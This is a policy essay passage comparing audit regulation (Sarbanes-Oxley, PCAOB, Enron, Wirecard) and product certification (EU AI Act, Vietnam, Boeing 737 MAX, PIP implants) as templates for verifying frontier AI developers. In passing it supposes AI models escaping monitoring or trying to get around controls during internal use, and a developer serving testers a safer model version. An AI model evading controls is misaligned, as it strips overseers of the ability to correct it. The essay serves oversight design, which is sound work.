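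An auditor who finds a problem can give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for a stated point, or an adverse opinion, which rejects them. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the audit. AI law should copy this rule, because a published refusal to give an opinion is much harder to overlook than a caveat deep in a long report.

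### From the finance department to the inspector

Suppose Larkfield signs a $12 million contract in December and delivers most of the service the following year. A finance clerk records the revenue, and a second employee must check the delivery dates before any of it enters the first year's figures. This check is an internal control, and management is responsible for making sure it works.

The audit committee, a group of independent directors, oversees this reporting and hires the outside auditor. The auditor picks a sample of contracts, compares the dates, and looks for evidence that the second employee made the checks. A partner who did not run the audit must approve the report before the firm issues it. The PCAOB may later select the audit for inspection and read the firm's files. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the PCAOB's members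 and approves its budget.

Companies do not write the rules for their own financial accounts or audits. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, a US government study of accounting as a model for AI, explains that an independent non-profit sets the accounting standards and the PCAOB sets the auditing standards, with the SEC overseeing both. Larkfield must therefore follow outside standards on when a contract counts as revenue, but it can choose its own danger line of 60% for its biology test.

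### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by nearly $600 million. It had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly checking its own work.

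When the SEC began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

After a second huge accounting fraud, at the telecoms company WorldCom, the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its main remedies were these:

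- The audit committee, rather than the finance chief, appoints, pays and oversees the outside auditor.
- Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit. The list, which the software company SailPoint summarises, includes bookkeeping, valuation, the design of financial systems and internal audit. The committee must approve other services in advance.
- The partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand the client to colleagues after five years. The firm can stay.
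- The chief executive and finance chief personally certify each annual and quarterly report, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.
- Management reports every year on whether its financial controls work, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on them.
- The PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and other firms that audit listed companies at least once every three years.

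In testimony to Congress, Cunningham (2025) criticised the Act as a one-size-fits-all response to public panic. He pointed out that the SEC and the stock exchanges had already begun more gradual reforms in the 1990s, including independent audit committees whose members could read accounts. Enron had such a committee, chaired by a former Stanford accounting professor, and it did not stop the fraud. Cunningham's criticism is stronger on cost, since checking controls is expensive for a small company. Congress later exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion on controls, which allowed researchers to compare exempt companies with those still covered.

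### Studies of the remedies

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, studied those exempt companies from 2007 to 2014. Managers still had to report on their own controls, but no auditor checked the report. The researchers used the companies' characteristics to estimate how many had wrongly described their controls as effective. They put the total saving in audit fees at $388 million and the earnings that companies lost by leaving weak controls unrepaired at $719 million. Investors also overvalued the companies by a total of $935 million until the weaknesses came out. These figures are rough because they depend on a statistical estimate of which managers were wrong, but it appears that an outside check would have been worth more than it cost. The companies' situation closely resembles self-assessment in AI.

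The best evidence on inspections comes from foreign auditors. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States, but some governments, including China's, long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors it could inspect more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. These differences did not exist before inspections began, which makes it more likely that the prospect of inspection caused them.

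The evidence for partner rotation is much weaker. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data and found no evidence that audits get worse during a partner's five-year term, and little sign that a new partner notices more.

### How many inspected audits fail

In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 64 audits at each of the Big Four firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that 8% had a serious deficiency (5% each at Deloitte and EY, 9% at PwC and 13% at KPMG). The rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Across all six firms, about one audit in eight had a serious deficiency. Among all the firms that the PCAOB inspected, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement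 for large audit firms this year* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a 2025 rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB counts separately.

A serious deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion when it signed. The accounts may still have been correct. The PCAOB also chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But these firms have had two decades of inspections, settled standards and millions of past audits to learn from, so there is no reason to expect the first AI auditors to do better.

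The Big Four's improvement may not be entirely real. Their deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022, stayed there in 2023, and then fell to 20% and then 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the latest drop at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% or 17%. EY credits the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The article suggests that the PCAOB's new board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, partly because the four reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. It describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

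Audit methods at four very large firms are unlikely to have become twice as bad in two years and then three times as good in another two. At least some of the rise and fall probably comes from changes in how strictly the PCAOB inspects. An inspector of AI verifiers could have an outside panel regrade a few old files every year, so that the public could tell whether the verifiers or the grading had changed.

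### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not apply because Wirecard had no American listing. But the EU had passed its own reforms in 2014, which restricted consulting for audit clients, limited how long one firm could audit the same company and strengthened public supervision of auditors.

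Much of the missing money was supposedly in accounts at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY skipped a basic audit check, getting confirmation directly from that bank, and relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. Germany's financial regulator also took the company's side for a time, banning bets against its shares and filing a criminal complaint against journalists who had questioned its accounts. In 2023 the German audit supervisor fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

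Rules on who appoints the auditor, or how long it stays, do little if the auditor accepts the client's own documents as proof of the most important point. Larkfield's verifiers should therefore get evidence from outside the company whenever they can. If Larkfield rents computing power, the cloud provider's bills will show how many chips it used and when, and a large training run that Larkfield had not disclosed to the verifiers would be hard to hide from the provider.

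### The inspector's position in December 2026

The PCAOB still inspects audits, but in 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it. The Senate removed that proposal. Six former board members had written to lawmakers that inspections had significantly improved audits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Chair Atkins SEC could handle PCAOB's work*, though former members are likely to defend their own institution.

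The SEC then replaced the PCAOB's leadership. The chair was forced out in July 2025, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members to the five-person board. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins expects new PCAOB members to bring board back* (2026) notes that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of EY, one of the firms the board inspects. The board's 2026 budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, versus 51 in the comparison period, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million.

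In August the PCAOB planned to close its office for investors' concerns (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is still pursuing enforcement, and in November it announced five new specialist units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). Christina Ho, a board member until January, blames the old PCAOB's structure for unchecked spending and inefficient inspections (Ho, 2026, *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*).

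Congress had tried to protect the board from both the audit firms and the government. Only two of its five members may be accountants, none may work for anyone else, and its money comes mostly from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so audit firms can't cut off its funding. The Act also allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The board is now going through its third overhaul in less than ten years, by Bloomberg Government's count. The safeguards against the audit firms have lasted better than those against the government. An AI equivalent would be just as vulnerable to government interference, and probably more so, because governments care more about which AI company wins than about which accounting firm does.

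### Which remedies AI law could borrow

| Sarbanes-Oxley remedy | Closest rule for AI developers | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors appoint the auditor | None; Illinois and the federal bill leave the choice to the developer | Partly |
| Auditors can't sell certain services to audit clients | Illinois bans financial interests; from 2029 California will bar auditors from reviewing controls they designed | Yes |
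| Audit partners rotate | None | Weakly, as there are few specialists and little evidence that it helps |
| Executives certify reports | State laws forbid false statements by the company | Yes for facts, no for the level of risk |
| An outside auditor reports on controls | The Illinois auditor must assess internal controls | Yes, almost unchanged |
| A public body inspects auditors | None in force; the federal bill would allow repeat assessments | Yes |

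Having independent directors appoint the auditor works in accounting because they represent shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. If Larkfield 5 started a pandemic, most of the victims would not own Larkfield shares, so the directors would not represent them. The risk committee would still be a better choice than the head of product to hire the verifier, but its members also benefit from a launch, so there is still a case for letting a regulator choose.

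Personal certification would be cheap, and it would be useful if it covered specific facts. Larkfield's chief executive, for example, could certify that the published scores include every run and that the tested model is the one on sale. The chief executive would then have a strong reason to ask about the eleven days without tools before signing. A certificate that the remaining risk is acceptable would be much less useful, because it would be hard to prove in court that the executive knew it was false.

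The Act also requires audit firms, when they register, to disclose what each client pays them for auditing and for other work. The same rule for AI verifiers would reveal that Larkfield supplies more than a third of its auditor's income.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Errors in accounts can be added together because they are all measured in money. If Larkfield overstates its revenue by $1.2 million and understates its costs by $1 million, profit is too high by $2.2 million, which is above the auditor's limit. A verifier cannot add a biology score that is three points too low to a monitoring system that misses one escape in twenty. Even the same three-point error would hardly matter at a score of 20%, while correcting it at 57% would stop the launch. A verifier can define materiality for some facts, for example by treating any error that could move a score across a threshold as material,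 but has no similar rule for the overall risk.

Accounting also has standards that its users have argued over for decades, so two competent auditors looking at the same December contract should reach almost the same revenue figure. Auditors find the work harder where the accounts depend on judgement. At BDO and Grant Thornton, the most common serious deficiencies involved testing estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, and testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on. AI auditors would be starting with the work that accountants do worst, because a catastrophic risk assessment consists almost entirely of estimates, with far less past data behind them.

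Unlike a past year's accounts, AI models keep changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so it recommends extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* responds to the complaint that AI moves too fast to audit. It argues that auditors have never examined every transaction. At a bank that processes millions of payments a day, they test the system that controls those payments. This is right about a rule such as "nobody changes the filter without a fresh test", which a verifier could check once a year. It is less convincing about the model itself. A bank's payment system changes little from one payment to the next, but Larkfield 6 may be able to do things that no control at Larkfield was designed for.

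Wrong opinions also come to light less often. Wirecard's accounts were false for years, but eventually somebody needed the €1.9 billion. Suppose a careless verifier approves a model that has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is:

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.95

The careless verifier would therefore have a 95% chance of a clean ten-year record. For a model with a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000, the chance would be 99.95%, so the public could learn almost nothing from a clean ten-year record about which verifier was right. This is the best argument for copying the PCAOB. Its inspectors check whether the auditor had enough evidence on the day it signed, without waiting for a company to fail. An inspector could check Larkfield's verifier the same way after any assessment, even if nothing had gone wrong.

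Finally, readers tend to mistake an audit opinion for a guarantee. When the PCAOB proposed rewriting auditors' general duties, the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents American audit firms, objected that the new wording would confuse investors about the level of assurance an audit provides (CAQ, 2023). CAQ's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) explains that inspection reports are not a full assessment of an audit firm either. CAQ has an interest in keeping expectations low, but its concern is reasonable. If professional investors can misread a form of opinion that is roughly a century old, newspaper readers will probably misread the first opinion on an AI model.

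### Records made at the time

The accounting profession's most useful advice for AI companies may be about record-keeping. The profession already has precise rules for auditors' own files, and these cover the kind of records that Germer wants from AI companies.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* (2004) requires audit files to show who did each piece of work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from the files what the team did and found. Auditors must keep evidence that contradicts their conclusion, and a team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement. If a step is missing from the files, the auditor needs persuasive evidence that somebody carried it out, and an oral explanation is not enough.

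The audit firm must close the file within 14 days of releasing its report. After that, staff may add material if they record a name, date and reason, but they may not delete anything. The limit used to be 45 days. Bramwell explains in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly* that the shorter period leaves less time for improper changes. This is a sensible concern because Arthur Andersen, a major audit firm, shredded audit documents.

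These rules would suit AI verifiers with hardly any changes, and developers should keep similar records of their own tests. For the biology test, Larkfield's software could automatically record which version of the model ran, with which tools, for how long and with what score. The testers would add their reasons for stopping at 57% and any objection from a colleague who wanted two more weeks. This would take them perhaps half an hour, and Larkfield could keep dangerous details in a restricted file.

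Accurate records can't show whether 57% is safe, and a company determined to deceive could falsify its records from the start. But it would have to do so before knowing which facts an auditor would ask about.

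## Product-safety certification as a model

Under product-safety law, somebody has to approve a product before it goes on sale. A company that makes pacemakers, for example, can't sell one in the EU until an outside body has approved it. Auditors, by contrast, judge whether a company has described its past truthfully. An auditor who finds a serious error in Larkfield's accounts can publish an adverse opinion, but Larkfield can go on selling its model.

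Conformity assessment is the procedure for making that decision. The assessor checks the product against a set of legal requirements. In self-declaration, the manufacturer assesses the product itself and signs a statement that it complies, as most toymakers do in the EU. In third-party certification, an outside organisation assesses the product and issues a certificate. When EU law requires third-party certification, the manufacturer normally has to use a notified body, an organisation that a national government has vetted for that kind of product and reported, or "notified", to the European Commission.

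A toymaker that checks its own paint must still meet a lead limit set by someone else, whereas Larkfield chose its own threshold for what counts as dangerous.

### Safety cases

Fixed requirements suit paint better than an oil platform, which may be the only one of its design. Regulators often make an operator show that its platform is safe enough in a document called a safety case. Britain made offshore operators write safety cases after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

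Larkfield might claim that Larkfield 5 gives amateurs no significant help in making a pathogen. It could argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and that the filter would stop the model from sharing that knowledge even if it had it. The evidence would be the score of 57% and a record of attacks on the filter. A reader can then see that if the model had no tools for eleven days of testing, the argument about its knowledge fails and the claim depends entirely on the filter.

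British operators must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Under that rule, Larkfield would have to buy the $1 million filter that it could skip under the FRONTIER Act bill's test.

A poor safety case can be worse than none, because people stop worrying. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards in the aircraft's safety case open and about 30% unclassified. Those involved had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. OpenAI's rule that a colleague must write a dissenting report on each training safety case is a sensible defence against that attitude.

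### Two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for eight sensitive areas (such as biometrics, education and recruitment) and AI safety components in certain regulated products. They must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out internal control, a form of self-assessment. The company checks that its quality management system meets the Act's rules and compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It then confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. No outsider takes part.

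Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality system and the documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data if needed, and can demand more evidence or tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. It can examine the trained model only after every other reasonable method has proved insufficient. If the system fails, the notified body must refuse a certificate and explain why. If the training data is unsuitable, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

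The route depends on the type of system, under the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43*:

| Type of system | Route | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose maker has fully applied recognised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the maker prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose maker has applied only part of them | Annex VII | 2 December 2027 |
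| System for any of the other seven areas, such as recruitment | Annex VI | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a product with its own EU safety law, such as a medical device | The procedure for that product, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |

The duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were late.

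Outside assessment is therefore compulsory in at most one of the eight areas. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will assess itself, although the Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other areas. Copying product-safety law does not guarantee an independent check.

Where a notified body does take part, the European Commission's *Article 31* requires it to be independent of the company and of the company's competitors. It can't sell consultancy that might conflict with its judgement, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The company still chooses and pays the body, but must declare that it hasn't made the same application to another, so it can't apply to several at once and use the most favourable result. Few notified bodies may be ready for companies to choose from. DEKRA (2026) announced in March that it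 was the first body accredited for biometric AI systems, but accreditation only confirms competence, and a government must still follow it with notification.

The Omnibus changes who the assessor works for in one situation, when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office then generally takes charge of any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission assigns the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and can withdraw the assignment if the body does the work badly. The company pays for the assessment. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, except that the Commission doesn't have to choose the assessor at random.

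### Why general-purpose models fall outside both routes

Larkfield 5 needs neither procedure, because the Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. The Act treats general-purpose models separately from AI systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) explains. Kaminski and Selbst write in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that legislators based the law on product safety and later added rules for general-purpose models that depart from that design.

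The split has a practical reason. Software for ranking job applicants has an intended purpose, so an assessor can check how accurately and fairly it ranks them. Larkfield 5 can write emails, debug software and answer questions about viruses, and no single purpose covers all of this. If another company turns it into a recruitment tool, that company must assess the tool, and Larkfield must agree in writing to provide the necessary information and technical access. The assessment would cover recruitment but probably not what the model can say about pathogens.

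This reasoning is sound for ordinary quality but much weaker for catastrophic risk. Larkfield's intended use for Larkfield 5 doesn't affect whether an amateur can get dangerous help from it. Regulators crash-test cars without asking where the owner plans to drive, and they could likewise test a general-purpose model for a short list of named dangers.

### Vietnam's list of high-risk systems

Vietnam's national AI law adopts the same basic design. Article 13 of *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026, the government portal's translation) requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment before it goes into service and again after significant changes. For some systems, a registered or recognised organisation must do the assessment. For the rest, the provider can do it or hire such an organisation. After a serious incident, officials can order a suspension, recall or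 new assessment.

In Vietnam, the prime minister issues a list that determines which AI systems need outside certification. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* puts the total number of high-risk systems at 46, and LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the list. Of the 15 systems outside transport, six need outside certification. They include surgical robots that act without a health worker confirming each adjustment, and software that stops welfare payments under ethnic policies to people it flags for suspected fraud.

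At least 24 of the 31 transport systems can be self-assessed, including software that steers an aircraft away from a collision without the pilot. Aviation law may require further checks, but the list requires outside assessment for welfare software and not for this aircraft software, so it looks more like a product of ministerial negotiation than a ranking by danger.

Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that only listed systems carry the heavier duties, so companies don't have to guess which ones do. But none of the six sectors covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. The classification also applies to models only when they form part of a particular system, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high medium and low*. Larkfield 5 would not be covered on its own but could be covered as part of a bank's automated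 lending system. Even then, the law would not require the provider to disclose the model's parameters to officials, while an EU notified body can examine them as a last resort. Most providers have until 1 March 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how the rules work.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

The closest parallel to an assessment body inside an AI company comes from aircraft certification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, but it lacks the staff to check every part. The law lets it delegate some of the work to the manufacturer's employees. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees itself and they dealt with it directly. From 2009, Boeing ran its own authorised unit, chose the members and had them report to Boeing managers. An FAA office of roughly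 45 people supervised the unit's 1,500 or so members, about one official for every 33.

These engineers had more formal power than Larkfield's vice president, because they made legal findings on the government's behalf. But Boeing paid them and was in a hurry to match a new Airbus.

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, and the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing first let it move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and allowed it to act repeatedly. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In 2016, FAA officials who didn't know how powerful MCAS had become agreed to leave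 it out of the pilots' manual. By November of that year, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the FAA kept its order in place for 20 months.

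Boeing had received a warning from its own staff. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, the company surveyed the employees who did certification work for the agency. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After an 18-month investigation, the House transportation committee included these figures in its September 2020 report on the crashes.

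The committee considered the engineers' dual role a conflict of interest and found several cases in which they had not passed important information to the FAA. In 2012, for example, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Members of the unit knew about this, but nobody told the FAA. The committee accepted that no rule had required Boeing to do so. In October 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions had also reported signs of undue pressure. It added that the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, partly because the agency had received information in fragments.

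Unlike some other inquiries, a committee the transportation secretary set up concluded in January 2020 that delegation was an appropriate and effective tool. Flying also became much safer over the decades when manufacturers' employees did this work. The crashes are strong evidence against delegation with little supervision, but much weaker evidence against letting a company's own staff certify anything at all.

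Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve each person the company selects for the unit. Unit members can speak directly to FAA specialists, and managers who interfere with them face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

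The Act also required an expert review, which was published in February 2024. Its 24 experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents, interviewed more than 250 people, and made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. They found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit gave managers fewer chances to interfere, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

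That last finding matters most for Larkfield. Managers still had influence over the engineers' pay after two crashes, a long grounding and a new law. An AI law would repeat the mistake if it let a regulator approve the vice president's appointment but let the chief executive decide the bonus.

The FAA also checks delegated work by doing some of it itself. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If the FAA finds many more faults in its weeks than Boeing does in its own, the FAA has reason to look closely at Boeing's work. An AI regulator could make the same comparison by examining every second major update itself.

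### The certifier that never looked at the implants

Outside certification can fail too. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to around 300,000 women in about 65 countries. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. A court convicted the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

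PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. It checked the quality system and design documents and made eight visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It did not test finished implants or examine PIP's purchase records. Employees later described hiding the evidence before inspectors arrived.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP wasn't using the approved gel. German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what the certifier's duties were.

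In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that certification exists to protect patients, but that national law determines when a careless certifier must compensate them. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

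The ruling shows that a certificate can mean little when the law doesn't specify what work the certifier must do. A duty to investigate suspicious evidence is also of limited use if the certifier doesn't have to look where such evidence would be. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closed much of this gap. Notified bodies must now audit manufacturers of higher-risk devices at least once a year, make unannounced visits at least once every five years, and test samples.

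### What would carry over to frontier models

Annex VII of the AI Act copies this newer regime only in part:

| | Higher-risk medical devices in the EU | High-risk AI systems under Annex VII | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | Notified body can refuse a certificate | Notified body can refuse a certificate | No outside approval before release |
| Checks after release | Audit at least once a year | Periodic audits, with no set interval | Yearly audit in Illinois from 2028; reports every six months under the federal bill |
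| Unannounced inspection by the verifier | At least once every five years | Annex VII does not mention it | Not required |
| Liability to the public | National law decides | National law decides; insurance normally compulsory | Federal bill would give licensed verifiers near-total immunity |

The power to stop a release is the largest difference. Authorities can act against a frontier model after its release. For example, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw one under Article 93 of the AI Act. But officials then have to find a problem. With certification, the company has to show that its product is safe enough, and it can't sell the product until testing is finished. That would give Larkfield's head of research a reason to want the testers to have their computing power on time.

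Without an agreed standard for overall risk, a certifier with this power could start with narrower conditions. Larkfield might need a certificate showing that it had completed the required biology test on the final version with all its tools, and that independent attackers had failed to get past the filter in a set number of days. The certifier should give reasons for any refusal and offer a quick appeal, since a two-month delay could ruin a small developer.

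Surveillance after approval matters because PIP sold implants that differed from its approved design. Certifiers can detect such a substitution more easily in AI. Nobody can tell industrial silicone from medical gel by looking at a finished implant, but a verifier with access to Larkfield's servers can compare the digital fingerprints of the certified model and the one on sale in minutes. The filter and the instructions around the model need the same check.

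An unannounced visit to Larkfield's offices might reveal little. The certifier would do better to open ordinary customer accounts under other names and repeat some tests through them, so that Larkfield couldn't give the testers a safer version of the model. The certifier could also demand the current logs at an hour's notice. The Omnibus lets the AI Office enter premises, copy records and question staff, but only for certain AI systems, such as those a company builds on its own model, and not for the model alone.

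The federal bill departs furthest from the lesson of PIP on liability to the public. Schmitt could at least ask a court whether her certifier had been careless, whereas someone injured by a catastrophe would have to prove wilful misconduct under the bill.

### A model that changes every week

Certification works best when the product stays the same. Suppose Larkfield updates its model every week and each update needs a full assessment of twenty business days. The assessments would take 1,040 business days a year, enough work for nearly five teams. By the time the assessors approved a version, Larkfield would have trained four newer ones.

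The AI Act partly addresses this problem for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning after release can change without one if its maker fixed the changes in advance and described them in the original documentation. American rules for medical devices allow a similar plan for AI software. Larkfield's certificate could, for instance, permit updates that improve the model's writing style, as long as Larkfield reran a short biology test each time and did not change the filter.

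If the limits allowed each weekly update to raise the biology score by half a point over the previous version, the score could climb from 57% to 60.5% in seven weeks without a breach. Larkfield should therefore compare each update with the last version the certifier fully assessed. Automatic tests could cover most weekly updates, and the certifier would return for any new tool, large training run or change to the filter.

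### A model that never goes on sale

If Larkfield keeps its next model for its own engineers, there is no sale for a certifier to approve. Article 2 of the AI Act, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. White & Case note that a company can put a system into service for its own use. From December 2027, Larkfield would therefore need a conformity assessment to use the model to rank its job applicants, but not to use it to write code for its successor.

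In other industries, product-safety law regulates dangerous products before they are sold. An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it first flies a prototype airliner, and a drug company needs permission before it gives a new medicine to volunteers. In both cases, the regulator approves a limited trial on less evidence than it requires for general sale, and can widen the limits as results come in.

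A permit for internal use could work the same way. Larkfield might first run the model on isolated computers with fifty engineers, then ask for wider access once it had shown that its monitoring caught the model's attempts to get around controls. The permit would have to come before the engineers began to depend on the model, because after that an assessor who wanted to withdraw it would have to ask the research department to stop work.
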